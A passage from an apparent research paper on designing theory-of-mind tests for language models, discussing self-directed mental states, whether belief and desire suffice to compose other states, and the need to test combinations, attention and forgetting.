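### The model's own states

Premack and Woodruff's definition of theory of mind includes attributing mental states to oneself, but tests of language models nearly always cover only the mental states of others. Liu and colleagues give an agent external observations as well as introspective ones, which cover its own beliefs, goals and emotions. Ma and colleagues leave open whether language models have early forms of mental states at all.

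When the tested model controls a figure in the game, a tester can ask it, "Do you know where the ball is?" or "What did you expect to find in the box before you opened it?" But the model can usually answer by rereading the record of the game, as it would to answer questions about any other agent. A right answer would therefore show that the model can interpret the record, but not that it has special access to its own mental states.

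The tester could compare a model's predictions of its own moves with an outsider's. The tester would stop the game, make a copy, and ask the model in the copy what it will do next, because a model that has announced a move in the original game may make it just to be consistent. A second model of similar ability would receive the same record and predict the first model's next move. If the first model predicts its own moves no better than the second does, there is no sign that it knows anything about itself that an observer could not work out. Even a clear advantage would show only that the model can predict its own behaviour, not that it has beliefs or desires.

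### Whether belief and desire are enough

One could object that test suites don't need a long list of states, because many states seem to be particular combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who hopes for a blue ball wants it and thinks it may be in the box. Someone who regrets a choice believes that another choice would have brought more of what they wanted. Sinhababu argues along these lines about intention, and Houlihan and colleagues predicted ratings of 20 emotions from what a player wanted, expected and got. On this view, a suite that tested belief and desire thoroughly would cover most other states.

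The objection that some mental states are made up of others is a good reason not to add a category for every mental-state word. But a model may understand the parts without being able to combine them. Liu and colleagues complain that existing work tends to study elements such as belief in isolation, without modelling how beliefs, emotions and goals affect one another.

A tester can check whether a model that handles beliefs and desires separately can also combine them. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time about what an agent believes and 90% of the time about what it wants, and a question about regret needs both. If the model's mistakes are independent and it has no trouble combining the two, it should get at least 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of the regret questions right. A score of 60% would show a difficulty that doesn't appear in the separate scores. *Jev-ToM* makes a related distinction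 between saying what someone believes and using that belief to predict or judge what they do.

The short list also fails to cover attention and forgetting, for a different reason. Both can be described entirely by what an agent ends up believing, but a model has to account for how the agent missed or lost the information. If every agent on every board notices everything in view and never forgets it, a model can get a perfect belief score without doing so. A suite can therefore keep its list of basic states short if it also tests combinations of them and includes agents that overlook and forget things.
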